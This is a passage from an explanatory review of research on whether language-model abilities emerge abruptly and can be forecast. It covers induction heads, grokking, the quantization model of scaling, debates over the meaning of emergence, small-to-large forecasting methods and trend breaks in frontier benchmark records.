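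Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training for *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, which is a broader measure than success with worked examples in a prompt. In models with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion it had reached about 0.4, where it stayed. At 0.4, the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the overall loss curve.

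Two experiments suggest that induction heads caused the improvement. One-layer transformers can't form these heads, and they never gained much in-context learning. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single layer was enough, one-layer models did gain it, and deeper models gained it earlier than before. The researchers also removed heads from small attention-only models and found that induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning. They didn't run removal experiments on their largest models, and had only 15 checkpoints from each. In those models, another change at the same time, such as learning to combine layers, could have produced both the heads and the improvement.

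This transition is abrupt during training, but models of many sizes go through it at about the same point and come out with about the same amount of in-context learning. The smaller models have the ability too, except those with one layer, so it would not count as emergent under the 2022 definition.

### Progress that test scores miss

A small network trained repeatedly on the same examples can memorise them early, while its score on new examples stays near chance. Much later, that score may rise sharply. Power and colleagues at OpenAI named this "grokking" in 2022.

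Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside small transformers that grok modular addition. This is addition that wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. The networks had learned to treat each number as an angle on a circle and to add the angles with identities from trigonometry, such as

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b.

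Once Nanda and colleagues understood this method, they could measure how much of it was present at each earlier checkpoint. The network first memorised the examples, then gradually built up the general method, and finally removed the memorised answers. Much of the progress behind the jump therefore happened while the network still scored poorly on new examples.

Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found something similar in a puzzle about bits. For example, a network might see 50 random bits and have to say whether an odd number of three particular bits are 1, without being told which three. There are 19,600 possible triples, and knowing two of the three bits doesn't help, because the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1. During training, the loss stays flat and then drops abruptly. The mathematical analysis shows that training strengthens the right solution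 little by little, "making continual progress that is invisible to loss and error metrics", rather than guessing triples until it hits the right one.

This complicates the mirage argument, because in the parity puzzle even the loss, a continuous metric, shows no progress. A smooth measure exists, but finding it requires looking inside the network and knowing what to look for. Nanda and colleagues knew only because they had already reverse-engineered the trained network, so their measure could not have been used to predict that first jump.

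Grokking occurs in networks trained repeatedly on the same examples, so it is an imperfect model for language models, which usually see most of their training text only once or a few times. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) studied networks that saw each example once. These networks had no chance to memorise a training set, so they did badly at first on old and new examples alike. They still built up useful internal features before they suddenly mastered the task.

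### A leap between two checkpoints

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, by Baherwani and colleagues at New York University, looks for the same kind of event in language models trained on ordinary text. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds at each size. Each training run has 154 checkpoints, spaced 1,000 steps apart after the first few hundred steps.

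The models had four simple tasks: finish the second copy of a string, complete a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continue a numbered list, and add the right name to a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". A model counted as having the ability once it gave the right token the highest probability.

Some of the smaller models never learned to copy the string, but all 20 models with 160 million or 410 million parameters did. Models of the same size learned it at very different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In the training runs plotted in the paper, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Baherwani and colleagues present this jump as evidence against the mirage explanation, because probability is a continuous metric.

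To find the cause, they ran a prompt through the first checkpoint that had the ability and recorded each head's attention pattern. They then gave the same prompt to the checkpoint before it, replacing one head's pattern with the later one and leaving everything else unchanged. They did this for every head and picked the 16 whose replacement most raised the probability of the right token. Replacing these 16 patterns together was enough to bring out the ability in the earlier checkpoint. Some of the changes are easy to interpret. In the sentence about Mary and John, one head at first put much of its weight on "John", and later moved most of it to "Mary".

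The experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because it tests the effect of changing one thing. It suggests that the earlier checkpoint could already use the information but had not yet learned where to find it. However, in all four tasks, except perhaps the numbered list, the answer appears earlier in the prompt. If a head tends to copy whatever it attends to, directing it to "Mary" nearly supplies the answer. The same intervention would reveal much less on a task such as multiplication, where the prompt doesn't contain the answer.

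The leap may also be less sudden than it looks. Pythia models train on about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps, and most neighbouring checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart. Induction heads took about 2.5 billion tokens to form in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied. A gradual change of that length would look almost instantaneous in most of the Pythia record.

The criterion for having an ability is a threshold, much like the multiple-choice grade. This threshold does not affect the jumps in probability, but it does affect the dates of emergence and the number of models counted as never learning.

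The main results also come from one prompt per task. Baherwani and colleagues chose this design because different prompts for the same task became solvable at different times. The average score on a benchmark with hundreds of prompts would therefore probably rise more gradually than the score on any one of them. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of 16 important heads for two copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for heads picked at random, so the prompts rely partly on the same heads.

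### Why learning can be abrupt

Baherwani and colleagues built artificial tasks with known correct attention patterns to find out what makes such patterns hard to learn. In one task, a small transformer read 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each determined by three of the originals as in the parity puzzle. The loss stayed flat for long periods between sudden drops. In the drop the researchers examined closely, two attention heads together learned to pick out the three bits that determined one output. When the researchers nudged every head towards the correct pattern, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

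Longer inputs made the search harder. In a second task, each cell in a row depended only on its close neighbours in the previous row. When each row had 512 cells, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps, but with a nudge it began to learn after about 100. Networks with more attention heads also did better on both tasks, perhaps because each head searches separately. This could help explain why larger language models learn such skills sooner.

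These results suggest how a change that happens suddenly during training could also look sudden when models of different sizes are compared. Suppose a model with 30 million parameters would need 250,000 steps to learn a skill, one with 60 million would need 150,000, and one with 120 million would need 90,000. If all three train for 143,000 steps, only the largest learns the skill. A graph of the finished models would show a jump, although the training time needed falls steadily with size. A slightly longer run would give the middle model the skill too. That fits the earlier finding that small models trained on more text can match much larger ones.

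### Abrupt changes that average out

Large jumps in overall loss are rare, and the bump from induction heads is an exception. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that averaging hides many smaller jumps. If thousands of examples each improve suddenly at a different time, the mean loss falls smoothly.

They separated the loss in two ways. First, they followed each predicted token on its own. Second, they divided each movement of the network's parameters into directions, much as one can divide a walk into a northward and an eastward part. For each token,

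change in loss ≈ Σ over directions of (slope of the loss) × (distance moved),

plus a correction for curvature. They then grouped tokens whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction.

The first test used a network with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the units, tens and hundreds, but not the sums that required carrying. In the group with the most carrying, only 51% of the tokens involved it. Dividing the loss into directions raised the figure to 97%. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, some groups corresponded to points of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. One group of noun phrases improved while another got worse, so part of the change cancelled out.

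The method is good at finding skills that the average hides, but it is weaker evidence that the network learned them abruptly. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, and call it hidden if that moment comes after the overall loss has levelled off. They set no minimum for the acceleration, so even a gentle curve has a "breakthrough" somewhere. In several of their examples, the ordinary loss on the same tokens is also smooth, so someone testing the model on those tokens would see gradual improvement even if the change along one direction inside the model were abrupt.

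### Many small jumps and one smooth scaling law

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turn this idea into a theory of scaling laws. They suppose that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. The share of predictions that use the *k*-th quantum follows a power law:

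share ∝ 1 / k^(α+1).

A model that has learned the first *n* quanta still makes avoidable errors on the predictions that need the rest. Adding up their shares gives

loss − L∞ ∝ n^(−α),

where L∞ is the loss that remains when every quantum has been learned. If each one takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the model's size N, and the avoidable loss falls as N^(−α). This is the usual scaling law. For Pythia, Michaud and colleagues measured α at 0.083, so a tenfold increase in size cuts the avoidable loss by about 17%. The curve is smooth because each new quantum improves only a tiny share of predictions.

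"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" showed that many abrupt gains can add up to smooth overall improvement. Networks were trained on 500 parity puzzles, some of which appeared in the training data much more often than others. They learned each puzzle abruptly, generally the common ones first, while the average loss followed a power law.

The results for real language were less clear. When the researchers compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but on most tokens it improved at several. Their explanation is that most predictions depend on many quanta. This makes the theory hard to refute from the shape of a curve, because a sudden drop can be attributed to one quantum and a gradual decline to many. They acknowledge the problem and say it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth throughout. They compared only one model at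 each size, so some of the sudden drops could be noise.

The theory makes other predictions that can fail, including one about how often models use each quantum. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens according to which parameters mattered for predicting them, and compared the sizes of the groups. On a logarithmic graph, the sizes should have fallen with a slope of −1.08, and the measured slope was −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result agrees with the theory. But that uncertainty is more than twice the size of α, and the result would also be compatible with many other theories.

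The theory also predicts that loss should fall with training steps at a rate set by α / (α + 1). *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates the effect of training steps. The original theory may also be wrong that extra parameters only provide room for more quanta, because Baherwani and colleagues found that larger Pythia models also learned the same skills sooner from the same text. The theory is still useful as a simplified picture, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a scaling law for developers who are running short of new text.

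On this theory, a benchmark score will jump if the task needs only one skill, or quantum, or ten that a model learns at similar sizes, but it can rise gradually if the ten are learned at widely separated sizes.

### Whether a sudden skill is an emergent one

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue that emergence, in complexity science, requires a new and simpler description of a system that still predicts what the system will do. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes water by a few quantities such as pressure and density, and ignores the position and speed of each molecule. They would therefore not call a skill emergent just because a network learned it suddenly.

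Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell list five kinds of evidence for emergence, at least some of which should be present: a new internal organisation that comes with scale, a rapid transition to such an organisation, compressed internal representations, a new set of basic elements for encoding regularities, and the ability to apply what was learned in one task to another. A benchmark curve, however steep, does not show how a network is organised internally. A computer program may fail every test until someone adds the last loop, but the three researchers would not call its sudden success emergence.

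They give the promising example of a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, which researchers found had formed an internal representation of the board. But they have doubts even about this example, because another study described the network's method as a large "bag of heuristics", and the evidence that the network used its representation of the board to choose moves was weak.

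Some of the work described above comes closer to their standard. "Add the angles" describes the modular-addition network far more briefly than a list of its weights, and it predicts what the network will do with new numbers. The rule for induction heads is also short. Neither describes more than a small part of what a large language model does. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell quote researchers at Anthropic on "the massive complexity underlying the model's responses", even to simple prompts, which suggests that a short description may not always exist.

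Their standard identifies the right kind of evidence but sets no threshold for how much simpler the new description must be or how accurately it must predict. They also write that if extensive training has in effect programmed a property into a network, "we would hardly describe the behavior as emergent". Applied strictly, this condition could exclude almost everything a language model learns.

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) argues the opposite. We fully understand the simple arithmetic each artificial neuron does, but nobody can predict from this what the whole network will be able to do. The only way to find out is to train it and see. Philosophers call this weak emergence, and on this view the abilities of language models are emergent whether they appear suddenly or gradually.

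Havlík objects to the 2022 definition because it depends on comparisons with smaller models. If developers had built only large models, nobody could have called any ability emergent, even though the abilities would be the same. He also rejects the argument that emergent abilities are merely in-context learning. A network does nothing without an input, so in his view the examples in a prompt are part of the system, and abilities that depend on them still belong to the system.

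The first objection is a good one. It shows that the 2022 definition describes a pattern across models but not how an ability works. But Havlík's alternative applies to every ability of every large network, so no test result could count against it, and it cannot help predict which abilities the next model will have.

His argument also relies on the extreme sensitivity of neural networks. Changing one starting weight by a ten-billionth can alter the trained network as much as replacing all the starting weights. That makes the individual weights unpredictable, but not necessarily the network's abilities. Repeated Pythia training runs with different seeds mostly reached similar accuracy.

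On Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell's account, a simple explanation of how a network adds would support a claim of emergence. But on Havlík's account, emergence is the lack of any practical way to get from the neurons to the ability, so a complete explanation would seem to weaken the claim. People may therefore disagree about whether language models have emergent abilities even if they agree on every experimental result.

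### From single skills to broad abilities

The experiments show that small networks can learn specific skills abruptly, and that all-or-nothing scoring does not explain every case. The evidence is strongest for finding the right token in a prompt, completing repeated text, and solving artificial puzzles. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to more sophisticated abilities or to models with more than a billion parameters.

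A broad ability such as mathematical reasoning draws on many skills, so it could improve gradually even if each skill appears suddenly, unless all the skills depend on one mechanism that forms late. Induction heads show that one mechanism can affect many predictions at once, but they form in the first 1% or 2% of a large model's training. The 13-billion-parameter and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 were both trained far past that point, so induction heads alone cannot explain why only the larger one could reliably do three-digit addition.

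To show that a broad ability arrives abruptly in a large model, researchers would need closely spaced checkpoints and many different prompts. They would also need to find a change to the network's internals that makes the ability appear early, as the transplanted attention patterns did in Pythia. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, reports that methods for explaining models have lagged behind the models' abilities. For now, such experiments are practical mainly for skills simple enough to test with a single next token.

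## Evidence from forecasting large models with small ones

Researchers can test whether an ability is predictable without knowing how it arises inside a network. They forecast a large model's score using only smaller or earlier models, then compare the forecast with the actual score. Wei and colleagues inferred from flat curves that nobody could make such forecasts for emergent abilities. One accurate forecast would refute that claim for the ability tested, while repeated failures by people who tried hard would support it.

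A forecast of a jump in scores must use only models from before the jump. Suppose four models, each twice as large as the one before, score 1%, 1%, 2% and 3% on a test, and a fifth scores 40%. An S-shaped curve can pass close to all five points. But the first four points would fit about equally well with a curve that rises sharply at the next size, one that rises sharply three sizes later, or one that levels off at 5%. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, point out that earlier methods for predicting scores on single tasks usually included models from beyond the jump.

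In a fairer test, researchers make the forecast without seeing the large models' scores. Most published trials do this using models that already exist, so researchers can still try several methods and report the one that worked. The most convincing forecasts were made before the large model finished training.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known early forecasts appear in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company forecast the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The forecast, which came from a scaling law fitted to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, was very accurate.

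OpenAI also forecast part of HumanEval, a test in which the model writes short Python programs. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. For each group it assumed that

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k),

where C is compute and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that solve a problem. A pass rate of 1% gives 4.6 on the left-hand side. Halving that gives a pass rate of 10%, and halving it again gives 32%, so the formula allows for steep climbs. With models that had used at most a thousandth of the compute, the forecasts were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

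These forecasts extrapolated from small models to a far larger one, but only for abilities that the small models already had to some degree. The formula applies only to problems that every model solves at least once in a large number of attempts. Outsiders can't repeat the forecasts, because OpenAI disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute.

The same report describes a task on which extrapolation failed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, when a good bet happened to lose or a bad one happened to win. The task came from a contest to find problems on which larger models do worse, and accuracy had been falling as models grew. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending it would have predicted a further drop in accuracy instead of a rise.

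### Counting rare successes

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, tried to forecast performance on tasks that small models seem to fail completely. They asked a model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its answers, until it had given one or two correct answers or made 100,000 attempts. They estimated its success rate by dividing the number of correct answers by the number of attempts. For example, one correct answer in 4,000 attempts gives an estimate of 0.025%.

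They then assumed that the success rate depends on the number of parameters N as

success rate = e^(−c × N^(−α)),

which gives a straight line when one plots log(−log(success rate)) against log N. They fitted this to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the results of a model with 2.4 billion. The table shows their forecasts from separate curves for each question. The two series of models learned from different mixtures of text and code.

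| Test | Forecast | Result | Error as a share of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The paper's abstract gives only the first of the four errors, which was probably small by luck, given the other three. Forecasts that used a single curve for each whole test were off by 9% to 21%.

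The counting method is also biased upward. If a model's true success rate is 1 in 1,000 and the tester stops at the first success, the estimate will be about seven times too high on average, because a few early successes produce very high estimates. The bias affects small and large models in much the same way, so it matters less for the forecasts than its size might suggest.

Emoji Movie, in which the model names a film from a string of emoji, is a standard example of an emergent ability. Forecasting it within 19% is impressive when an ordinary test would have shown mostly zeros. But the 2.4-billion-parameter model succeeded only about once in 400 attempts, so the trial never reached the steep part of the curve. The forecast also covered only a small increase in scale. The largest model had 1.6 times the parameters of the next one and, because the amount of training text grew in proportion,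 about 2.6 times the compute.

Hu and colleagues found that success rates grew faster than their formula allows on five of eight other tasks, which required learning an odd rule from examples in the prompt. The remaining three had too few successes to judge. They proved that a chain of reasoning steps would not cause this if each step followed the formula, because the hardest step would eventually limit the whole chain. They suggest that a network may contain two mechanisms for the same task, one of which improves faster and eventually takes over. If so, forecasts from small models that show only the slower mechanism will be too low. They fitted this idea to their curves afterwards and made no forecasts with it.

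Counting also doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses drown out any tiny improvement.

### Bringing the jump forward

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took on the case in which every available model is still at chance. They fine-tuned small models, which here means training them further on examples of the test task. A fine-tuned model begins to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss, and so at a smaller scale, than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt. More fine-tuning examples bring the jump further forward. Their method uses this pattern in reverse:

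1. Fine-tune checkpoints of a small model on different numbers of examples, D.
2. For each D, find the pretraining loss E at which scores start to rise above chance.
3. Fit the formula E = k × (log D)^α + C to these points.
4. Reduce D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, and read off the loss at which a model without fine-tuning should begin to succeed.

The researchers tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They used checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model to forecast where the jumps would come, then compared the forecasts with the jumps in the 7-billion and 13-billion versions. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss, their criterion for success. They then withheld the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed.

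| Benchmark | Compute at the jump, as a multiple of the compute used for the earliest successful forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | 3.9 |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 |

Du and colleagues found that models stay at chance on tests including MMLU and GSM8K until they reach a certain loss. So it is possible to forecast an ability that no available model shows. But Snell and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts reach much less far than the thousandfold in OpenAI's coding forecasts, and the larger models' scores already existed.

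A tolerance of 0.1 in the loss can be generous. Snell and colleagues also forecast when Llama 2 would begin to solve the difficult programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, of which its 70-billion-parameter version solved only 0.16%. They predicted that this would happen after the loss fell by another 0.15, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 in the loss changes the predicted size by a factor of nearly three. For smaller models, the same error changes the predicted size by a smaller factor, because their loss falls faster as they grow. Nobody can check the APPS forecast, because Meta never released a Llama 2 of that size.

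The method requires a named task and a set of training examples. These are easy to find for school mathematics but much harder to find for a long job that combines many skills, and fine-tuning may also help less with such a job. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the network or brings out an ability that was already there.

### Why multiple-choice scores resist forecasting

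In a second paper, published in 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues examine why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict even though loss is easy to predict. To score a question, a tester starts with the probability the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it might write next. The tester then divides that probability by the total for all the listed options, and marks the answer correct if the correct option has the largest share. These last two steps also depend on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options.

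Here is an invented question with four options, put to two models.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 2% | 4% |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 1%, 1%, 1% | 5%, 0.5%, 0.5% |
| Right option's share of the total | 40% | 40% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Mark | Right | Wrong |

The larger model gives the right option twice the probability that the smaller model does, as a scaling law might predict. But the right option's share of the total probability on the listed options stays the same, and the Brier score gets worse. The larger model also gets the question wrong, where the smaller model got it right, because it gives one wrong option a higher probability than the right one. Even a perfect forecast of the right option's probability would not have predicted this wrong answer.

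Schaeffer and colleagues measured this on five families of models and 12 benchmarks. On a set of hard school science questions, the logarithm of the right option's probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. For the right option's share of the probability given to all the options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Averaging over many questions doesn't help, because an unexpected rise in one wrong option doesn't cancel a fall in another, so a forecaster would have to predict every option on every question. The wrong options tend to gain probability along with the right one, which gives some hope of predicting them, but the amounts they gain differ by factors of ten or more.

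Wu and Lo give an example from MMLU, a question about which way heat does *not* flow. The right answer is from cold to hot without external energy. Small models gave that answer an average probability of 18%, and gave 29% to the option that would be right without the "not". A model that is starting to learn physics may therefore do worse on this question until it also learns to account for the negation.

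Researchers tested 56 models on all 14,042 MMLU questions and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. On the hardest questions, scores first fell with scale and then rose. On the easiest, they rose, fell and rose again. These opposite trends can cancel out in the average. If accuracy falls from 60% to 55% on easy questions and rises from 10% to 15% on an equal number of hard ones, the average stays at 35%. The average rises sharply once both groups improve together.

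Wu and Lo's forecasting method splits the questions into three groups and extends separate curves for the easiest and the hardest. It then averages the two and converts the result into accuracy. On MMLU it predicted the rise in accuracy, which an S-shaped curve fitted to the same small models missed. But the test was not blind, because Wu and Lo located the jump by looking at the full graph and then used only the models before it. They also chose the shapes of their curves to match the trends they had seen. For the easy questions they used a fifth-degree polynomial, a type of curve known to be unreliable outside the data it is fitted to. The grouping is more useful for explaining flat curves than for predicting what follows them.

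### How often the trends fail

The tasks that researchers choose for a new forecasting method may be unusually predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks on which an earlier study had tested models. As loss fell, scores improved along a smooth curve of the expected kind on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores jumped, got worse, changed direction, fluctuated or showed no trend.

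A developer can't assume that the standard formula will work on a new task, though another method might still forecast the 28 tasks it didn't fit. Even a good fit may not carry over to another team's experiments. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a study whose models had losses too similar to reveal one. The trend was clearer in a study with a wider range of losses.

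The choice of text for measuring loss can also change which training data looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On a conversational question-answering test, models trained on RedPajama seemed to reach good scores sooner when the researchers measured loss on C4, but models trained on C4 seemed to be ahead when they measured it on computer code.

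Some of what looks like unpredictability in large models may come from poorly tuned small experiments, though the evidence here concerns loss and not abilities. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied how a scaling law for loss depends on training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the parameters. They fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no usable law. With 64 a law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so a badly tuned small model is a misleading basis for a forecast. Even with good tuning, small errors in the fitted law grow as it is extended to larger models.

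### Learned forecasts, expert solutions and upper bounds

If no single formula fits every task, a network might learn the different curves from examples. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, NeuNeu, on the histories of 144 training runs. The models in those runs had 90 million to 1 billion parameters and were scored on 66 tasks. NeuNeu forecasts a model's scores for the rest of a new run from its scores in the first 20% and the probabilities the model gives to individual words of ordinary text.

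NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves, even though the researchers gave the curves the true future loss. It also worked on models of up to 12 billion parameters and on one with a different architecture. NeuNeu gives a range with each forecast, and the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

A forecast can miss a jump on one task and still have a low average error. If NeuNeu were exactly right on 65 tasks and 30 points too low on the remaining one, its average error would be under half a point. Many of the scores also change little during training. On MMLU, guessing the average score from past runs gives an error of 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for NeuNeu. NeuNeu also needs results from the start of the run, so a developer can't use it to forecast scores before paying for any training.

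Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, look for signs of progress in models that still fail at a task. They give a model an expert's written solution and record how well it predicts each successive token. A model that can't solve an olympiad problem may still assign a high probability to the crucial step after reading the steps before it. The researchers combine 80 such measurements, some of which give extra weight to rare words or to points where the model is unsure.

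Patel and colleagues tested the combined measure on 18 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and six difficult benchmarks. It ranked the models on benchmarks not used for calibration with a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The correlation for loss on ordinary web text was 0.36. In a separate test, a measure of this kind forecast accuracy over an 18-fold range of training compute with about half the error of other methods. The ranking result is useful for choosing between existing models, but it doesn't show at what scale an ability will appear. The approach also needs solutions to learn from. Patel and colleagues used solutions written by stronger AI models, which would be unavailable for a task that no person or model has solved.

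Most of these methods predict what a model can do straight after pretraining, but the models people use have been trained further. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses scores from thousands of open models to estimate upper bounds for such models. For each of six benchmarks, it estimates the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute should fall below. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, for example, this score is 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

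Zhang and colleagues fitted the curves to models from one period and checked them against models from the next, usually about three months later. On four benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. A two-point shortfall would still mean twice as many models above the curve as expected. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the old curve because developers had found better ways to train them. The trial compared old and new models only within the same range of compute, so it tests whether a curve holds over time but not whether it extends to larger models.

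### Forecasting the moment

These methods would still not predict when a particular training run will gain an ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict this for individual random seeds, and published the rules and pass marks before running the tests. The ability was completing repeated text, which requires two attention heads, and Howe used the first of them as the early sign.

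Howe trained 30 tiny transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, typically 975 steps after the early sign. Howe used half of the runs to set a margin of error of 150 steps either way, and the forecasts for the other 15 all fell within it. The loss curve was equally good for ranking the seeds, but it gave only 50 steps of warning, and by then the jump had practically begun.

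Under new conditions, the rule was right for 10 out of 10 seeds of a wider network and for 9 out of 10 in a new artificial language. It failed in two further experiments. In one, the language made the first head useful for another purpose, and the head formed in all ten networks that Howe had prevented from gaining the ability, so the rule gave ten false alarms. Adding the requirement that the network's behaviour show an early change at the same time removed the false alarms. In the other, halving the learning rate more than doubled the 975-step gap between the sign and the jump. But in 80 runs the sign had appeared about 84% of the way to the jump, and a new rule based on that proportion passed a fresh test on all five seeds.

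This is the most careful forecast of a jump so far, and it covers one simple ability in networks small enough to train on a single graphics card. Using the method on a frontier model would require knowing an early sign of the ability, and researchers don't know one for most of the abilities that worry them. It would also require many practice runs to calibrate the timing, and developers of frontier models usually have only one run.

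### The unpredictability that is left

The average score over many tests is the easiest to forecast, because jumps on different tasks come at different times and partly even out. It stays predictable only while training methods stay much the same, as the rising bound in mathematics shows.

How far ahead performance on a single task can be forecast depends on whether small models ever succeed at it. If they do, even once in thousands of attempts, forecasters can extrapolate from their success rate, and OpenAI's coding forecasts spanned a factor of 1,000 in compute. If all the small models perform at chance, the longest successful forecast reviewed here spans a factor of about four. That refutes the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable in principle, but a developer whose next model will use ten times the compute of the last would need a longer forecast.

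The moment of a jump is the least predictable. Snell and colleagues can roughly predict the pretraining loss at which it happens, but it also varies between random seeds. This order of predictability is a problem for safety, because a dangerous ability is a single task and its timing matters. All of these methods also need an existing test.

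## Evidence from the record of frontier models over time

Forecasts from small models compare systems by size or compute, while the public record of frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, orders them by release date. A score can jump when plotted against one of these measures without jumping when plotted against another. Suppose a score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in training compute, and a developer increases compute tenfold every two years. The score then rises by 5 points a year. If the developer releases nothing for four years and then releases a model with 100 times the compute, the published score jumps by 20 points at once, although the relation between score and compute has not changed.

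Releases also differ in more than scale. A company may use different training text, a better harness or more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. A break in the record is therefore evidence about the pace of AI development, but only weak evidence about emergence in the 2022 sense.

### What would count as a break

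Anyone who claims progress has broken its trend needs a baseline, such as a line fitted to earlier models' results, and an uncertainty range for the new result. The new result must also lie further from the line than earlier results usually did. It helps to choose the date of the supposed break in advance, because a bent line will fit almost any noisy series a little better than a straight one.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5.3 Codex set a record of 156.2 in February 2026, with an uncertainty range of 153.7 to 159.7. That range includes both the previous record, 155.1, and the next one, 158.6, so neither increase is evidence of a sudden jump. The record rose by about 14 points from March 2025 to March 2026, and no single increase was larger than 3 points.

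A change of slope is easier to detect because it draws on many models. Epoch AI looked for one by comparing how well trends with and without a break predicted results for models left out of the fit. Three of four measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, with a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, which is based on a test called WeirdML V2. That test allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not focused on such conditions. The 2024 break is fairly well supported and coincided with a change in how developers trained and ran their models.

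### Tasks measured in human time

The best-known record of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of the successful times. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

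chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs and β sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the work, and models usually finish much faster than people do.

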